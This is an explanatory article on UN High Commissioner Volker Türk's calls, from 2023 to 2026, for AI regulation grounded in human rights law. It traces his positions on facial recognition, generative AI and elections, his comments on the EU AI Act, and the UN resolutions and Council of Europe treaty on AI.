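# Volker Türk's calls for AI regulation based on human rights

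## The High Commissioner's office, human rights law and the first calls on AI, 2021 to 2023

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer and long-time UN official, became the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official, in October 2022. Since February 2023 he has argued that governments must regulate artificial intelligence and that human rights law already provides the principles for doing so. He began with general warnings, but by November 2023 he was sending the European Union comments on individual provisions of its AI Act.

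Türk cannot make any of this happen himself. The UN General Assembly created his post in 1993. He leads the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), whose Geneva-based staff monitor abuses, publish reports and advise governments on their laws. A High Commissioner can criticise any state by name, but cannot pass a rule, fine a company or order a police force to switch off its cameras. The Human Rights Council, a separate UN body of 47 elected states, can ask OHCHR for reports, appoint independent experts and open inquiries into particular countries. It also adopts resolutions, but these are not legally binding on states or companies. So when Türk calls for regulation, he is usually asking a national parliament or a group of governments negotiating a treaty to write it.

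### The law behind the calls

Treaties bind the states that join them. The most important one here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy in Article 17. In OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor and a former president of Chile, explained how it applies to AI. States must not violate the right themselves, and they must also pass laws that protect people from intrusion by others, including companies. The covenant binds governments, so it reaches software firms through the laws that states are supposed to pass.

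Privacy is not absolute. A state may restrict it if the restriction passes three tests.

- Legality: a law must permit the restriction and specify in detail the circumstances in which it applies.
- Necessity: the restriction must serve a legitimate purpose and be capable of achieving it, and no less intrusive method may work as well.
- Proportionality: the purpose must be important enough to justify the harm, counting the combined effect of other measures already in place.

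To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose police use live facial recognition to look for five wanted people at a protest of 50,000, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. That produces about 50 false matches (49,995 × 0.001). Even if all five wanted people are there and the software finds every one, officers receive about 55 alerts, of which only one in eleven is correct.

A real system did worse in a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* reports that the software falsely flagged about one person in 200, or some 600 a day. At that rate, the hypothetical protest would produce about 250 false matches. The technology has improved since the trial, so a police force today could reasonably claim a much lower rate.

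A general power to keep public order would not meet the legality test. The law would have to spell out who can go on the watch list, for what crimes, and what police may do with everyone else's face. Catching wanted persons is a legitimate purpose, but the scan must also be necessary. Police who already have five names might arrest those people at home or give officers five photographs. If that would work as well, the scan fails the necessity test and cannot be justified.

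Even if it would not work, police must still show proportionality by weighing five arrests against 50,000 face scans, about 50 mistaken alerts and an unknown number of people who will skip the next march because they do not want the state to know they were there. The outcome depends heavily on what the five have done, since the scans are easier to justify for a planned bombing than for shoplifting. Better software would only partly help, because even with no false matches, police would still have scanned 49,995 people they had no reason to look for.

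Türk considers scanning protests indiscriminate and the risk to rights unacceptable. But the legal scholar Gabrielli, in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, ties the danger of abuse and arbitrariness to the absence of adequate safeguards, which suggests that good safeguards might change that conclusion. The tests set out what a government has to justify but leave the weighing to officials, so two honest officials could apply them to the same protest and disagree.

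Human rights law places far fewer obligations on companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, give them a responsibility to respect human rights, mainly through human rights due diligence. This means that a company keeps checking what harm its products do or could do to people's rights, acts to prevent or reduce it, and accounts publicly for what it did. OHCHR wants companies to do this throughout the life of an AI system, consult the people affected and publish the results. If a company finds harm it has no meaningful way to reduce, it should drop that use. But a company that ignores the Guiding Principles breaks no law unless a state has written due diligence into its own statutes.

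### Bachelet's report of 2021

Türk inherited most of his position on AI from his predecessor, Michelle Bachelet. The Human Rights Council had asked OHCHR for a report on AI and privacy, and Bachelet delivered it in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. She was concerned about systems that sort, score and identify people. She warned that an error rate that looks small becomes serious when an agency applies the system to a whole population. She also argued that because an AI prediction is only a probability, it should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion for a search or an arrest. She cited a Dutch court that had stopped a welfare fraud detection system for infringing privacy. The system had targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods.

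Bachelet asked for two things that news coverage tends to conflate. She wanted a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, whatever the safeguards, and her examples were social scoring by governments and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. For high-risk systems that might become acceptable, she wanted a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist.

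The moratorium was to cover live facial recognition in public spaces until authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. They also had to adopt a list of earlier OHCHR recommendations. A government that met these conditions could, in principle, use the technology. Bachelet welcomed efforts to "limit or ban" it, but she formally recommended a moratorium to states.

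Bachelet had already used Türk's favourite word, "guardrails". In the press release for the report, which the New Zealand news site Scoop carried, she asked for "human rights guardrails" on AI.

### Türk's warnings in 2023

Türk's first widely reported statement on AI came on 18 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Dawn's *AI poses 'serious risk' for human rights, says UN* (2023) reported that he was "deeply disturbed by the potential for harm" of recent advances and urged businesses and governments to develop effective guardrails quickly. He did not say whether the guardrails should be laws.

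He was clearer on 12 July 2023, at an event alongside a session of the Human Rights Council. In *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (2023), he argued that when people talk about limits on AI, they are really talking about regulation, and he contrasted two approaches to it. One focuses on managing risk and leaves developers largely to assess themselves, which he thought gives the private sector too much responsibility and leaves large gaps. The other, which he favoured, builds human rights into every stage, from the choice of training data to the use of the finished product. He called for assessments before, during and after use, independent oversight, and remedies for people harmed by a system. He also said governments should apply their existing laws on data protection and competition.

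Facial recognition was one of his main examples of harm already under way. He said it could lead to "mass surveillance of our public spaces, destroying any concept of privacy", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UN High Commissioner says facial recognition could lead to destruction of privacy*. He also warned against letting the industry decide that self-regulation is enough, a mistake he said governments had already made with social media. He was less strict than Bachelet on bans, saying that technologies that cannot comply with human rights law should be banned or suspended until protections are in place.

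In the speech, Türk suggested an international advisory body that would publish its findings and recommend how to bring rules into line with human rights. AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023), from a coalition that campaigns for digital rights, overstated his proposal by praising him for seeking a "global agreement" on AI regulation under the UN. Such an advisory body could not bind anyone, and neither could resolution 53/29 on new technologies, which the UN Human Rights Council (2023) adopted the same month.

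By the autumn OHCHR was also addressing the companies directly. Its B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology firms, held a summit on generative AI and human rights in Geneva on 30 November 2023, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). Türk opened it by calling generative AI "a paradox of progress", a technology that might solve hard problems but also undermine human dignity. According to Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner urges human rights-centric approach to mitigate risks*, he worried about lost creative work, discrimination, and growing inequality where people lack social protection. More importantly, he told an audience that included those companies that the Guiding Principles and similar guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, might not be enough, and that AI also needed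 legal and multilateral rules, as reported in Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*.

Elections came up at the summit, and a week later, on 6 December (The Swiss Times, *High Commissioner for Human Rights concerned about AI*, 2023), Türk spoke to reporters in Geneva about the risks AI posed to them. More than 70 countries, with about half the world's population, were due to vote in the coming year, and he noted that these would be among the first elections since generative AI became widely available. In the full statement, which a Malaysian group published as *Atrocities and violence dominate concerns on Human Rights Day* (2023), he saw "obvious risks of unusually powerful propaganda and disinformation" from a growing range of actors. He asked states and technology companies to respond to harmful content in ways that protect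 free debate, and to use human rights law as their guide in dealing with speech that incites violence or discrimination. He did not ask governments to outlaw the material. The caution makes sense, since a government facing an election has reason to call its critics' speech disinformation.

### The open letter on the EU AI Act

Türk's open letter to the European Union (2023), dated 8 November, was the closest he came that year to a binding rule. The EU's Parliament and member governments were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, a law that would bind companies and most public authorities across the EU. OHCHR attached an annex of specific demands to the letter. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July 2026, so the demands can be checked against both laws.

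OHCHR wanted lawmakers to class AI systems by the harm they could do to human rights, not only by technical or safety criteria, and the Act largely does so. Its high-risk class, which carries stricter duties, includes uses in policing, migration, employment and access to essential services, mainly because of what they can do to people's rights. In 2026 lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the category that brings some AI in physical products into the high-risk class, but this has little bearing on OHCHR's concern.

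OHCHR objected to a proposal that would have let a company decide for itself that its system was not high-risk and so escape the stricter duties. It argued that this would create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement. Aszódi (2023) had attacked the same idea that September in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, a statement with 118 organisations. Lawmakers kept the proposal despite these objections, with conditions. A company can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it judges that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The company must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments keep these rules but simplify the registration.

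Biometric surveillance was the most contested issue. OHCHR backed the Parliament, which wanted to prohibit live facial recognition in public places, and in July Biometric Update had told its readers to expect "a total ban". On 8 December, while negotiations were still under way, EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) cited Türk's support in urging negotiators not to give way. The final text forbids police to use live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing persons and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency the approval can come afterwards. At the invented protest,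 police could therefore lawfully scan the crowd if the five were murder suspects and a judge had agreed that the scan was necessary and proportionate, but not if they were shoplifters. The Act classes searching recorded footage after the event as high-risk but allows it.

The related demands had mixed results. Lawmakers banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, as OHCHR had asked. Their ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, but not police interrogations. They also banned using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, but not gender.

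OHCHR supported a ban on tools that predict whether a particular person will offend. The adopted ban is again narrower. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a tool that helps an officer assess a suspect using verifiable facts linked to a crime stays legal. Tools that forecast crime by neighbourhood also stay legal.

OHCHR also asked that public and private users of AI thoroughly assess its effect on fundamental rights, with the people affected taking part. Lawmakers required these assessments from public bodies and from private firms that provide public services, and for some uses in credit and insurance, but did not require anyone to consult the people affected. OHCHR opposed a blanket exemption for national security, but member governments obtained one.

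Türk deserves little of the credit or blame for this. The Parliament held most of these positions before he wrote, and he had no vote. The member governments mostly won on the points where they disagreed most sharply with OHCHR.

The 2026 amendments left the bans on biometrics and crime prediction unchanged. They added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. The larger change was to delay the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists biometrics and migration among the uses affected, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds law enforcement. One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies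 need in order to comply were not ready. OHCHR had warned in its letter that the Act gave standard-setting bodies a pivotal role, but its concerns were secrecy and the absence of human rights experts, not delay.

Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their makers substantially modify them. But systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

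## What Türk said in 2024 on generative AI, elections and surveillance

In 2024 Türk told technology companies to apply the existing Guiding Principles. He also wanted governments to adopt binding rules, though he said so clearly in only one document. AI was the main subject of his visit to California in February, but he spent very little time on it in his global updates, his regular speeches to the Human Rights Council.

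### The year's statements

Early in the year, in *Human Rights*, Türk (2024) set out eight priorities ahead of the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting due that September. In the sixth, on technology, he made his firmest demand of the year, that regulation and "binding industry-wide standards" replace self-regulation by technology companies, with provisions on due diligence, transparency and accountability. Where the risk to rights is particularly high, as in law enforcement, he wanted a pause until safeguards are sufficient. In a separate passage on the economy, he called for more laws requiring companies in general to carry out human rights due diligence.

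He took a softer line in California, where he gave a keynote on generative AI at Stanford Law School on 14 February to about 50 students and academics, according to The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024). He said that companies and countries had "largely failed" to uphold human rights as AI developed, and that human rights law should guide its regulation. On the same trip he met with OpenAI, Meta and Google, and staff from Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and other firms attended his university events. Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers* (2024) quotes his message to the companies: "You have already existing obligations and you need to apply them". He was referring to the Guiding Principles, which are not binding.

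Türk addressed his global updates to governments. His 4 March speech has two sentences on AI, totalling 47 words in the text that allAfrica published, and lasts about 35 minutes in the UN's recording, Türk's *HRC* (2024). He warned of election disinformation and saw an acute need for "robust regulatory frameworks" on generative AI. His June speech, Türk's *HRC56* (2024), does not mention AI. In September, in *Human Rights Are Our Mainstay Against Unbridled Power*, Türk (2024) spent about 120 words on poorly regulated digital technology and named AI once, to ask that its benefits reach the people most in need. He also wanted human rights law to anchor the Global Digital Compact, which states were then negotiating. The UN's news summary, UNOG's *UN Human Rights High Commissioner delivered Global Update* (2024), omits the AI passage. Türk had many other subjects to cover, including the 55 conflicts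 he counted under way in March.

In November he opened the UN's annual Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva. Nearly 4,000 people had registered, about a third of them from the private sector and 7% from governments, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Thirteenth session of the Forum on Business and Human Rights* (2025). Türk listed unlawful AI-powered surveillance among the abuses involving companies, alongside pollution by the fossil fuel industry and the displacement of Indigenous peoples. He said voluntary measures were insufficient and asked for coherent regulation of business as a whole, not specifically AI.

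Türk did not spend 2024 repeating one demand for binding AI law. He also did not spend it asking for "guardrails", the word he had favoured in 2023. The word does not appear in the three global updates, and in the document with the eight priorities, which he called the Vision Statement, he used it only about international financial institutions.

### Generative AI

Türk's most general complaint about generative AI, which he made at Stanford, was that its training data almost inevitably contains hateful and discriminatory ideas, which the models can then spread. He saw a threat to the rights to non-discrimination, privacy, work and access to information. He said deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) had already spread "hatred and misogyny". He also blamed the narrow outlook of the people who build these systems. He told Axios that a product that seems good to a small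 group in San Francisco may look very different elsewhere, and he thought many developers did not know the consequences of what they were making.

His main remedy was due diligence. For example, under the Guiding Principles, a company that sells a model for ranking job applications should test whether equally qualified applicants get different scores when their names suggest a different sex or ethnic origin. If they do, it should fix or withdraw the model and publish what it found. In February Türk told companies to do this kind of work without waiting for new rules. The Vision Statement would add a law allowing a regulator to penalise a company that skipped the test.

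### Elections

Türk called 2024 a "mega election year", with votes in more than 60 countries, home to nearly half the world's people. One of his two main fears was that generative AI makes propaganda cheap to produce and social media can spread it at a "mind-boggling" pace. The other was that campaigns with data on individual voters can send each group messages that play on its own fears, a practice he compared to brainwashing. He thought immigrants and LGBTQ+ people were likely scapegoats. The rights at stake are the right to vote and take part in public affairs, under Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the right to seek and receive information, under Article 19.

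Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor on the panel that followed the keynote, was more worried that people who know anything can be faked may stop believing things that are true. He argued that this distrust gives liars more power, according to *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024), an account by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake.

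Türk's proposals on elections were vague. In March he asked for "robust regulatory frameworks" but did not say what they should require, or of whom. In the Vision Statement he wanted governments and companies to act in time to keep the digital space open and safe, while fully respecting free expression. When Axios asked whether the companies were taking the problem seriously, he said elections were on their minds but he lacked the data to know whether that was enough.

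The March speech also gives reason to doubt that AI was the main danger. Türk discussed the countries whose elections worried him and cited jailed opponents, barred candidates, restrictive voting laws and a cancelled vote. He did not mention AI in connection with any of these countries. UN News' *'Mega election' 2024 could be a landmark for democracy* (2024), which covered the speech, did not either.

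Research on the year's elections mostly supports that order of concern. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of election-related AI use and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. In the deceptive cases, people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. In the Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. They thought it had inflamed political debate, however, and cautioned that data on voters' behaviour was scarce.

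The strongest example for the opposing view is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, partly because of the undisclosed use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. But the intelligence files the government had released mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden payments for promotion, neither of which requires generative AI.

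As far as anyone can tell, the AI disinformation that Türk feared did not decide the elections of 2024. He was right that the technology makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap. The 2024 elections are weak evidence about later ones, because the AI tools available then were much less capable than today's.

### Surveillance

Surveillance had been one of Türk's main themes in 2023, but he said much less about it in 2024. He did not raise surveillance technology in his global updates of March or June. In September he spoke of technologically "advanced" repression and the "wholesale exploitation of our data", and in November of unlawful AI surveillance. He also condemned transnational repression, in which governments, often using digital tools, pursue critics who have fled abroad. This threatens free expression as well as privacy, because exiles who think their phones are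 compromised have good reason to keep quiet.

He also asked for less in the Vision Statement than in his November 2023 letter to the EU. The letter backed a prohibition on live facial recognition in public places, while the Vision Statement calls for a pause on AI in law enforcement, which is closer to the moratorium Bachelet recommended in 2021. Bachelet named specific technologies and set conditions for lifting the moratorium, whereas Türk named a whole field and did not say who would decide when the safeguards were sufficient. Taken literally, his pause would stop a police officer from using AI to translate a witness statement, which he almost certainly did not intend. He may not have changed his mind about facial recognition, since the technology chapter is short and covers topics from data to vaccines, but the letter is more specific about what governments should stop using.

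### The argument and its weak points

Türk never laid out his case as a formal argument, but his statements add up to one:

1. Human rights law already covers the harm that AI does to people.
2. Companies will not prevent enough of this harm voluntarily.
3. So states must legislate, and human rights law tells them what the legislation should contain.

According to Stanford's *The Human Rights Dimensions of Generative AI*, OHCHR's B-Tech Project holds that the harms of generative AI are harms to internationally protected rights, not just to society in general. If an employer rejects women because of their sex, that is discrimination whether a manager or a model made the choice.

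It is much less clear that an engineer can work out from the law what to build. Consider a hypothetical tool that flags benefit claims for fraud in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, it catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, so an honest person has the same chance of being flagged in either. But if 100 claims are fraudulent in the first group and 300 in the second, a flag is much less reliable in the first. There, the tool flags 80 fraudulent claims and 90 honest ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. In the second group, it flags 240 fraudulent claims and 70 honest ones, so 77% are correct. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its flags, and the right to non-discrimination does not by itself settle which matters more.

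OHCHR replies that human rights give companies and regulators a clear framework. In UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, the office pointed to its taxonomy of the risks that generative AI poses to human rights, which people implementing the EU AI Act have used. A company can learn from a taxonomy that it should check for discrimination, but not which of the two measures to use. Türk conceded in the Vision Statement that, although experts understand well how human rights apply to digital technology, the people who have to act on this often lack the capacity. He proposed a Digital Human Rights Advisory Mechanism, a service supported by his office that would help states and companies write their laws and policies.

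In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) also rejects the charge that human rights are too abstract to be useful, but argues that legislators need to turn them into more concrete rules. That seems right. The charge is a strong objection to relying on the treaties alone, but Türk wants legislation, and legislators can choose a measure.

The companies have a partial answer on the second step. Alex Walden, Google's head of human rights, told the Stanford panel that many companies, including hers, already apply the Guiding Principles. Türk's best support came at the November forum from a vice-president of Cotopaxi, an outdoor clothing company. She said the company uncovered abuses in its supply chain every year despite robust due diligence, and called for mandatory measures to complement the voluntary ones. But making clothes is very different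 from developing language models, and Türk offered little evidence about how well AI companies carry out due diligence.

The larger difficulty is that human rights treaties do not bind companies, and Axios pointed out that a long effort to turn the Guiding Principles into enforceable international law had not succeeded. Türk therefore overstated his case when he told companies about their "existing obligations", at least if they took him to mean legal ones. But this gap supports his third step, because it gives states a reason to write the duties into law. In November he could point to a recent example, the EU's June 2024 directive requiring due diligence from large companies. Legislatures can also weaken such duties, as EU lawmakers did in December 2025 when they agreed to confine the directive to the very largest companies and delay it until 2029.

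Legislation also has drawbacks. Stanford Law School wrote in its description of the February event that practical ways to limit AI's risks without stifling innovation "remain elusive". At the November forum, a vice-president of the International Organisation of Employers called for respect for human rights alongside innovation and jobs, and asked for help for smaller firms. Compliance work could hurt small firms most, since a large company can spread the cost over many more customers.

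Türk answered that coherent rules give companies clear guidance and make competition fair. This makes sense for companies under the same rules, because a careful developer no longer loses business to a careless one. The argument is weaker for a developer whose rivals are in a country without such rules. Türk also did not estimate what his proposals would cost. He openly accepted delay for police technology, since that is the purpose of a pause. The objection is a good reason to write the rules carefully and help small firms follow them, but a weak reason to leave high-risk uses unregulated.

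Rules against disinformation are riskier, because governments can use them against their critics. Khan (2021), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, found in *Disinformation and Freedom of Opinion and Expression* that laws against "false news" typically fail the tests that human rights law sets for restricting speech. In the March speech in which he asked for rules on generative AI, Türk also criticised a new Russian law that further punishes people convicted of spreading supposedly false information about the armed forces.

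In September, however, he wanted disinformation, hate speech and incitement to hatred all "stopped in their tracks". Human rights law treats these differently. Article 20 of the covenant obliges states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but no article obliges them to prohibit falsehood. Türk did say in the same sentence that free expression and privacy must be "front and centre". In July 2025 he again presented human rights as the guide to tackling disinformation, according to ReliefWeb. But a government that wants to silence its critics can quote his call to stop disinformation and ignore what he said about free expression and privacy.

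A narrow rule is much safer. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the primary and save their votes for November. A law against impersonating a candidate to mislead people about voting would cover those calls without restricting political argument. Türk did not propose anything this specific in 2024, and his case would have been stronger if he had.

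The third step faces a different problem with surveillance, because the states that would have to write the law also carry out the surveillance. Peggy Hicks, a senior OHCHR director, told the Stanford panel that technology was advancing fastest in the areas where the UN had asked for a pause, and that legislators were creating exemptions for national security and law enforcement. She said her office had raised these concerns since well before generative AI and had "yet to make progress on that front", according to Stanford HAI.

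## OHCHR in the UN's AI negotiations, and how states answered, 2023 to July 2026

Between July 2023 and December 2025, UN member states adopted about ten texts that deal wholly or partly with AI, and in July 2026 they held the first meeting of a new forum on AI governance. They repeatedly agreed that human rights apply to AI. None of these texts is binding, which helps explain why many passed without a vote. OHCHR has no vote in the negotiations, but it can comment on drafts.

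### The ban that the Council left out

The Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29 without a vote on 14 July 2023, two days after Türk's speech in Geneva on regulation. The Council drew attention to much of what Türk wanted, including impact assessments, human oversight, remedies, and regulators strong enough to enforce the rules. It also wanted training data audited for bias.

The digital rights group Global Partners Digital says in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) that it also pressed for a recommendation to halt or ban AI that is incompatible with human rights law, as Bachelet had proposed in 2021. The six countries leading the talks (Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea) settled for weaker wording. The Council recognised that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but did not say which ones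 or ask any government to stop using them.

The Council gave OHCHR three tasks. The first was to report by mid-2024 on the UN's human rights work on digital technology and the gaps in it. The second was to expand its capacity and advise states on AI, but only at their request. The third was to do more work on how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles, with a report due in 2025.

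The mapping report came up in early September 2024, when Omar Zniber, the Moroccan ambassador who was then the Council's president, held an informal discussion on AI. According to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*, he said the report confirmed that principles such as equality, accountability, necessity and proportionality still apply to digital technology. The Council had no text to adopt that day, and the discussion soon turned to access. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, said 2.6 billion people were still offline and none of the 100 leading computing centres capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. A discussion paper by the ambassadors of the Gambia, Luxembourg and South Korea also focused on that gap, and Zniber had passed their conclusions to the diplomats negotiating the Global Digital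 Compact in New York.

### "Refrain from or cease"

The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, took up the idea of a ban five months after the Council had avoided it. Its resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that nobody could run without breaking human rights law, or whose risks to human rights are excessive, "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place.

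The wording merges Bachelet's separate calls for a ban on AI that can never comply with human rights law and a moratorium on AI that might comply. The condition about safeguards makes sense only for systems that are risky but could be operated lawfully, because safeguards cannot fix a system that is impossible to operate lawfully.

The Assembly used the clause again on 21 March 2024, in a resolution led by the United States, but left out the condition about safeguards. Read literally, the new version is stricter, because governments would have to give up a risky system altogether, not just until they had made it safe. The drafters probably did not intend so large a change. The resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors besides the United States and passed without a vote, Mishra reported for the UN's news service in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

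States agreed easily partly because the Assembly did not say who decides whether a system can be operated lawfully. A government that scans protesters' faces can support the clause, declare that its own cameras comply, and keep using them.

Civil society groups including Access Now and Privacy International praised the clause in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN*, and asked states to add bans on specific technologies such as emotion recognition. They also had several objections to the resolution:

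- It covers only non-military AI.
- It promises partnerships to close the digital divide but no money.
- It gives the people affected by AI too weak a part in decisions.
- It treats AI as a solution to problems, such as climate change, that persist for lack of political will.
- It says too little about human rights in its passages on development.

They also disliked the fact that the United States had taken the text straight to the full Assembly, bypassing the usual committees.

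The military exemption is the most serious of these problems. As the groups pointed out, the resolution has no test for telling military from civilian AI, and many systems can be used for both. Software that finds survivors in drone footage after an earthquake could also find targets. The complaint about development matters less, because the "refrain from or cease" clause covers development projects too.

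China led the next resolution, on international cooperation to build countries' capacity in AI, which the Assembly adopted that July. A government with few engineers and no large data centre may need that capacity more urgently than limits on a technology it can barely afford.

### Who gets to write the rules

The UN's own High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made a similar point in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the group drafting a Council of Europe treaty, and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its group of Western countries.

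This statistic shows that most of the world was missing from the groups where richer countries discuss AI, which is a fair complaint by the experts. It doesn't show that 118 governments had agreed to nothing, because the sample leaves out the UN's own texts, namely UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The report also says that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but no other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7.

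They recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both open to the whole UN membership. That same month, states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future.

Türk also got something close to the advisory mechanism he had proposed in early 2024. By 2026, OHCHR was running a Human Rights Advisory Service set up under the Compact.

Argentina later withdrew from the Pact and its annexes, as its delegate reminded a UN meeting, according to the UN's transcript. The Compact had created no legal duties, so leaving it did not change Argentina's legal obligations.

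### From consensus to votes

In July 2025 the same six countries brought a new resolution on digital technology to the Human Rights Council. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025), Czechia's delegate welcomed its use of the Assembly's language on refraining from AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The official entry for resolution 59/11, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), shows that it also passed without a vote. The Council had therefore accepted roughly what campaigners had wanted in 2023.

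The new resolution gave OHCHR the added task of studying what states must do, and what companies should do, over the whole life of a technology. The sponsors also wanted regular meetings between UN bodies that often work separately, and a meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaigners could compare what works. The total estimated cost was $107,200. OHCHR published its study on 18 June 2026 and centred it on human rights due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

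China's delegate thought the rules on which non-governmental organisations could attend the meeting were unclear. He also objected to wording that lacked consensus among states, without identifying it. China still joined the consensus, "given the importance of the subject matter". Earlier that morning, it had refused to join the consensus on a resolution about civil society. In both debates, China wanted tighter terms for non-governmental organisations.

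OHCHR also tried to influence a separate UN review that year, of the results of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in the early 2000s, by sending comments on the first full draft of the outcome document. The General Assembly adopted the document as resolution 80/173, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

By then the Assembly no longer had a consensus on human rights and technology. In late 2025 it updated its 2023 resolution on the subject, strengthening the language on due diligence and asking companies not to export surveillance technology where there was a significant risk of abuse. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, reported a vote of 174 to 2, with 2 abstentions, apparently at the committee stage. ISHR called the text strong but wanted future versions to include the Council's standards on mass biometric surveillance.

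The United States was probably one of the two opponents. In a statement republished in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), its mission said it had refused to negotiate many of the resolutions in the Assembly's human rights committee that session and had voted against them. The list of resolutions has at least 38 entries. The mission said its votes "did not signal an argument over the merits" of the causes involved. It objected to resolutions it saw as performative, and argued that the UN exists to help countries solve problems, "not to impose global governance".

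This was a sharp change from March 2024, when Linda Thomas-Greenfield, President Biden's ambassador to the UN, introduced the American resolution. She spoke of a responsibility "to govern this technology rather than let it govern us" and hoped the talks would be a model for later ones on military AI. In 2025, the Trump administration voted against an Assembly resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. According to the UN summary of the meeting, the resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

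The Trump administration has a point about performative resolutions, since the Assembly had twice adopted the "refrain from or cease" clause without creating any way to check whether governments were obeying it. But that is an argument for better follow-up, in which the administration was even less interested.

### A treaty, with exceptions

Governments did write a treaty outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts reporting to the Human Rights Council, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

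The convention requires that activities throughout the life of an AI system be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The Working Group says each state decides how far, "if at all", the convention's measures apply to other companies. So the convention covers a welfare office that hires a firm to score benefit claims, but it may not cover a supermarket that buys similar software to screen job applicants. It also has exemptions for national security and defence.

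The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature alone does not oblige the United States to carry it out. The convention is narrower in scope than the Assembly's resolutions, which address companies as well as governments and, in theory, every country, but it legally binds the states that ratify it.

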